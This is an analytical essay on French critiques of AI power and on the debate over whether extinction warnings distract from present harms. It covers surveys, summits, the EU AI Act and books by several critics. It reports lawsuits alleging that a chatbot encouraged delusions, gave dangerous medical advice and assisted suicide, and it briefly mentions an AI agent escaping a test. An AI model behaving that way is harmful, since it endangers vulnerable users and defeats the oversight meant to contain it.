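In Lux's English summary, Prévost complains mainly about concentrated power. He argues that society has let a few techno-oligarchs seize it, and that they use "shock and awe" to keep control of AI. The summary doesn't specify which freedoms are at risk or how AI threatens them, and it doesn't mention labour, surveillance or mining.

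The publisher, Lux, ends by asking what people can do about this "amalgam of authoritarianism and capitalism" but doesn't answer the question. The nearest thing to a remedy in Prévost's journalism is his 2026 column urging the French left to take up the protests against AI and data centres. The column proposes a campaign, but its supporters would still have to decide which laws they wanted.

Other French critics are more specific. Irénée Régnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique* ("the technological ultimatum"), covers most of the harms that technocritics usually discuss. Citing the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, he reports that European data centres used about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 and could use between 290 and 369 in 2035. Their share of all electricity would rise from about 2.5% to nearly 7.5%.

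Régnauld writes that US immigration agents use face recognition on their phones in the street every day. He adds that French police use the same kind of technology illegally, and cites a March 2026 investigation by the news site Disclose. He also says the industry exploits hundreds of millions of people, many of them in poorer countries, who maintain AI systems, label training data and moderate social networks. That number looks too high, because the World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work of any kind, including translation, design and programming.

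The surveillance example supports Prévost best. A police officer who can identify anyone in a crowd has power over people's freedom to protest, and gets it from software far less capable than AGI.

### The distraction argument

Lux contrasts an imaginary threat, the end of time, with a real one. Many critics go further and say that the imaginary threat hides the real one. In NVO, for instance, Pouré writes that belief in human extinction lets technology giants steer democratic debate and influence the rules for their own industry.

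The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some of what would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more.

Those who make the argument conclude that people should talk less about extinction.

Critics have mostly made this argument in the press. Torben Swoboda and six co-authors noticed that academics had rarely examined it closely, and reconstructed it and two other common objections in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The group is not neutral, since one of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. But their step-by-step version is still useful because it shows how much the argument depends on its third premise.

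If the chance of extinction were one in ten, few people would call talk of it a distraction from present harms such as biased hiring software. Anyone who argues that it is a distraction must already believe, as Prévost does, that the risk is very small, so the argument can't help to show that the risk is small.

The second premise is a factual claim, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, have tested part of it. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient hypothesis after seeing the answers. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects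 on society or about its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightened public forgets about everything else. But a survey participant can call both dangers serious, while a parliament that spends a week on one has a week less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people reacted to some headlines in a survey. They could not measure how years of such coverage affect readers, lawmakers, editors and the foundations that fund research.

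The best evidence that extinction talk distracts from present harms is the agenda of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit concentrated on the most advanced models. More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, signed an open letter protesting that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, in favour of speculation about remote existential risks. The two concerns did compete here, because a summit has a fixed number of seats and hours.

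Lawmakers in Brussels had more time and dealt with both. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after a year of headlines about extinction. The act bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by the police, and makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce large-scale risks. In *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), an interview with two French journalists, Olivier Tesquet dismisses the act as almost harmless and unused. Even if he is right, the industry's lobbying for lighter rules explains that better than talk of extinction does.

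Present harms are also the subject of lawsuits. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

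The eight states sued a month after Coxon's resignation put extinction back in the headlines, so talk of extinction evidently did not stop them from acting on present harms. Nobody can say how many more states would have sued if there had been less of it. The suits are also weak evidence about the harm that most concerns Prévost, a few companies having too much power, because it is harder to bring a complaint about that than for a family to complain to an attorney general about a chatbot's advice to a teenager.

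Critics of AI's present harms can even benefit from the fear of extinction. On 2 October 2026, while the French press was still discussing extinction, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) used a play on "apocalypse" in their title, *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?* ("the real AI-pocalypse?"), to draw readers to what they consider the true dangers of AI, those to democracy. Prévost's subtitle works in much the same way, and his book would probably have sold fewer copies if it had been called "why AI threatens civil society".

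Some remedies would help with both kinds of danger. Outside audits and a duty to report accidents would help whether the accident was a teenager's suicide or an AI agent escaping from a test. A pause on training larger models would slow the construction of data centres, which is much of what the protesters want. Régnauld criticises people who treat a halt or moratorium as the only solution, because a halt leaves in place the capitalist order that programs and finances AI. He has a point, since a pause would not take face recognition away from police who already have it. That is a reason to ask for more than a pause, but the protesters could still support one.

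### Reviews and neighbouring books

Prévost's book seems to have received few reviews, and no prominent hostile ones. Hubert Guillaud, a longtime digital technology journalist, reviewed it in November 2024. Framablog, the blog of the free-software association Framasoft, republished the review in March 2025. Guillaud reads the book as describing a political programme and asks whether there is any alternative to technofascism.

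His reading avoids a difficulty in the book, because if the prophets have a programme, it matters less whether they believe their own prophecies. Readers can judge them by what they do with power. There was much more to judge by the time Framablog republished the review. Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting the federal workforce. Musk has often warned of extinction, which fits Prévost's account. But he justified the cuts by talking about waste, and hardly needed the threat of extinction to make that case.

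*Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (Durand Folco, 2026), published in the Québec journal Possibles, covers the same subject without citing Prévost. It does cite Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL, and another book from Prévost's publisher, Lux. Durand Folco, who teaches at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, thinks the transhumanist and longtermist vision persists in Silicon Valley but was soon overtaken by a more openly anti-democratic ideology. He traces this ideology to the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants a state run like a company, with a chief executive as king.

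Durand Folco lists seven steps in Yarvin's plan for taking over the American government, including campaigning openly for autocracy, purging the civil service, ignoring the courts and closing the universities and traditional media. None of the seven requires the public to fear a superintelligence. If Yarvin has replaced the longtermists as the main influence on the elite, Prévost described its religious language just as it was adopting blunter language. However, Durand Folco calls his own work interpretive and did no fieldwork, and the panic of September 2026 suggests that the religious language is still in use.

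The closest book to Prévost's is *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), by Tesquet and Nastasia Hadjadji. Its subtitle means "how the techno-fascists took power". Tesquet and Hadjadji define "technofascism" as the meeting of authoritarian libertarianism and a fascistic way of governing. Authoritarian libertarians want free markets along with a strict social hierarchy. This definition is narrower than Lux's "amalgam", because a country could be both capitalist and authoritarian without meeting it.

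Like Prévost, Hadjadji thinks religious talk hides something more ordinary. She says Thiel's biblical references distract people from a strategy of financial conquest. He wants to help the companies he has invested in, above all Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the American military and immigration police. Tesquet, her co-author, gives more weight to feeling. He thinks these men experience the present as a threat to their existence and often confuse the end of the world with their own. The two disagree about how much of the apocalyptic talk is belief and how much is cover, and the same tension runs through Prévost's case.

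Hadjadji and Tesquet also make a narrower distraction argument. Tesquet complains that people pore over Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist and pay less attention to his recent investments, for example in uranium enrichment, which could help to power AI. This argument is easier to check, because anyone can compare the press coverage of the two. The complaint also applies to some extent to Prévost, since a book about prophets keeps readers' attention on prophecies. Hadjadji would rather focus resistance on data centres, resource extraction and private control of infrastructure.

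Jean-Louis Missika, one of their interviewers, raised a good objection. He said that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley, and that the other company heads came round to Trump out of pragmatism and would adapt again if the Democrats won. If he is right, many of the people Prévost describes as believers have no programme beyond staying on good terms with the government, which is worrying for different reasons.

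Régnauld disagrees with Prévost on a related point, writing that the technology industry is not a uniform ideological bloc. He also warns the French against blaming everything on America, because he sees the same reactionary temptation taking root in France. He gives a fuller answer to the question Lux leaves open. He wants citizens to control how technology is designed, with a role for unions and public services, a right not to digitise some activities, and social ownership of some infrastructure under democratic control. He admits that his answers are imperfect and tentative.

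Two American books from 2025 attack the industry's claims more directly. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, asks whether Silicon Valley's plans are physically possible. He points out that Earth would remain a better home than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Lux's unsupported statement that AI cannot end the world needs this kind of argument, although the difficulty of living on Mars has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

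*The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats doomers and boosters as two sides of one movement, as Prévost does. It also argues that the products are much less capable than either side believes, because a language model strings words together without understanding them. In *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("artificial intelligence does not exist"), Samuel Lamoureux reviews a book along these lines and praises it for putting AI back into the long history of technologies and mass media. On this view, chatbots closely resemble the other machines that employers have introduced since the industrial revolution to raise productivity and cut labour costs.

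This comparison makes AI seem less magical but not harmless, since machines can take people's jobs. It also doesn't depend on AI being bad at the work. Régnauld thinks that criticism based on AI not working has already lost some of its relevance, because people have made AI part of their jobs and daily lives. He cites the researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who in effect makes the distraction argument against the sceptics. Sætra argues that critics who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" lose sight of the models' real effects on society and delay a political response.

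Régnauld also borrows a distinction from the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury that helps separate the strong parts of Prévost's case from the weak ones. Functional criticism is about whether a technology works, while normative criticism is about justice, autonomy and the good life. Prévost's claim that AI cannot end the world is about what the technology can do, so it becomes harder to defend each time the models improve. His claim that AI threatens people's freedoms is mostly normative, and better models make it more pressing.

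### The French advocates of AI safety

Some people in France think the public hears too little about AI's future dangers. Pause IA campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a Paris non-profit, works on research, training and policy. French AI-safety advocates say official reports understate future risks.

The best-known official report came from the government's commission on AI in March 2024. Its members included people whose companies sell AI, among them LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, France's leading developer of language models. The report was fairly calm. The commission did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment or to speed up growth automatically, and it asked for public investment of about €5 billion a year. A few months earlier, while Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules,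 the French government had joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding obligations for general-purpose models in the AI Act.

This is awkward for Prévost. He could reply that his subject is Silicon Valley, and that Mistral, a smaller European company, has its own reasons for reassuring the public. But he says the industry was delighted by the media panic of September 2026, and by the same reasoning Mistral should welcome books that say AI cannot end the world. If commercial interest can explain both the warnings and the reassurance, it doesn't show which is right.

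In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley meeting and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". Régnauld opens his book with the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, telling the leaders there that AI was an opportunity and they should get rid of whatever slowed it down. The day before, Emmanuel Macron had announced €109 billion, most of it private money, for new data centres in France. Régnauld thinks commentators made too much of the clash between the United States and Europe, since both wanted to digitise everything, whatever the consequences. Neither the American nor the French government was using fear of extinction to promote AI that week.
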